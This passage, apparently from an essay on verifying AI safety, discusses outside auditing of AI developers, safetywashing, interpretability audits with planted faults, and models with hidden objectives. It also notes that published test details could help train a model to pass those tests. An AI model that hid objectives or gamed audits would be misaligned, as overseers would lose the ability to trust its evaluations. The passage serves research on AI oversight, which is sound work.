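NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who think OpenAI has retreated from Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that assessors have narrow scopes and can't read the company's internal messages. She adds that only two of the assessor groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for these assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees,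 and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### Too little interpretability, or too much for show

Seth and Sankarapu's theory suggests a different danger, that companies and governments will neglect interpretability altogether. Seth and Sankarapu describe an "incentive gradient", the combined effect of three pressures that favour quick behavioural tests over the study of a model's internals. Companies want to release models quickly, governments want their own AI industries to compete, and behavioural tests are easier to carry out. Once regulators accept behavioural tests as proof of safety, lawmakers are likely to copy that standard into the next law, which makes the tests even harder to replace.

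Seth and Sankarapu treat this loop as a reason to expect the gap to persist, but they do not claim to have proved that it causes the gap. They cite Google DeepMind's change of direction as evidence of a retreat and name Anthropic as the main exception, though Anthropic has since made a similar change. But both teams may have been responding to their research results at least as much as to commercial pressure.

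As long as no regulator gives developers credit for interpretability, a developer in a hurry has little reason to do it for show. If a regulator began to accept circuit diagrams as evidence, that developer would have reason to produce whichever diagram passed with the least work. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge this risk in their own proposal.

Their pilot would require evaluators to publish failed reproductions. This would help against selective filing, but it would not reveal analyses that the developer ran and abandoned before the pilot began.

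A safety score can also rise without any improvement in safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested dozens of language models and found that many scores on benchmarks that supposedly measure safety closely tracked general ability. A developer could therefore train a more capable model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues want safety researchers to focus on measures that don't improve automatically as models become more capable.

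Interpretability scores could mislead in the same way. Suppose an auditing agent with white-box tools finds 40% of planted faults one year and 60% the next. The tools may have improved, or the agent may just have become better at asking questions. AuditBench's comparison with an agent that can only chat with the model would help distinguish the two. If that agent's score also rose by 20 percentage points, the developer would have little basis for crediting the interpretability tools.

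### Publishing the evidence and checking the auditors

Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the debate about outside verification has started in the wrong place, because developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Cotra thinks outside investigators should work more like scientists, forming hypotheses, looking for evidence in many ways, and publishing as much of it as they can.

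Cotra gives three reasons for publishing. Developers could learn each other's methods in enough detail to copy them. Scientists outside the companies, who would share the harm of a catastrophe but gain less from moving fast, could join the debate about standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to benefit from hiring a friendly one. A verdict alone gives readers no good way to tell whether the evaluator investigated properly.

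METR itself can't always meet this standard. Cotra acknowledges that its report on the Hugging Face incident left out the investigators' prompts and code, and Anthropic's redactions in November removed much more. Publishing every detail of a test could also help a developer train a model to pass it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* starts from the premise that publication alone can't be enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and only experts can interpret them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep, secure access to this information, including model internals, and to publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work under this system.

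Brundage and colleagues propose keeping auditors independent by having them disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. People who move between auditors and developers would have to wait before starting certain work. The paper also calls for urgent study of payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

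In the Gujarat experiment, the threat of decertification did not prevent false reports, which suggests that new payment models deserve to be tried as well as studied. An auditor of auditors would also need a way to tell which reports are wrong. For interpretability, tests with planted faults are the best candidate.

Cotra disagrees with Brundage and colleagues mainly about whether developers' claims are ready for auditors to verify. Cotra has the stronger case on claims such as "this model has no hidden objective", which no auditor knows how to confirm. But an auditor could already verify a simpler claim, that the developer has reported every interpretability analysis it ran on a model before release. The developer would register each analysis when it began, and the auditor would compare the register with the company's computing records and interview the analysts. The developer could then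 no longer run five analyses and report only the one that found no problem, and the auditor would not need to decide which analysis was right.
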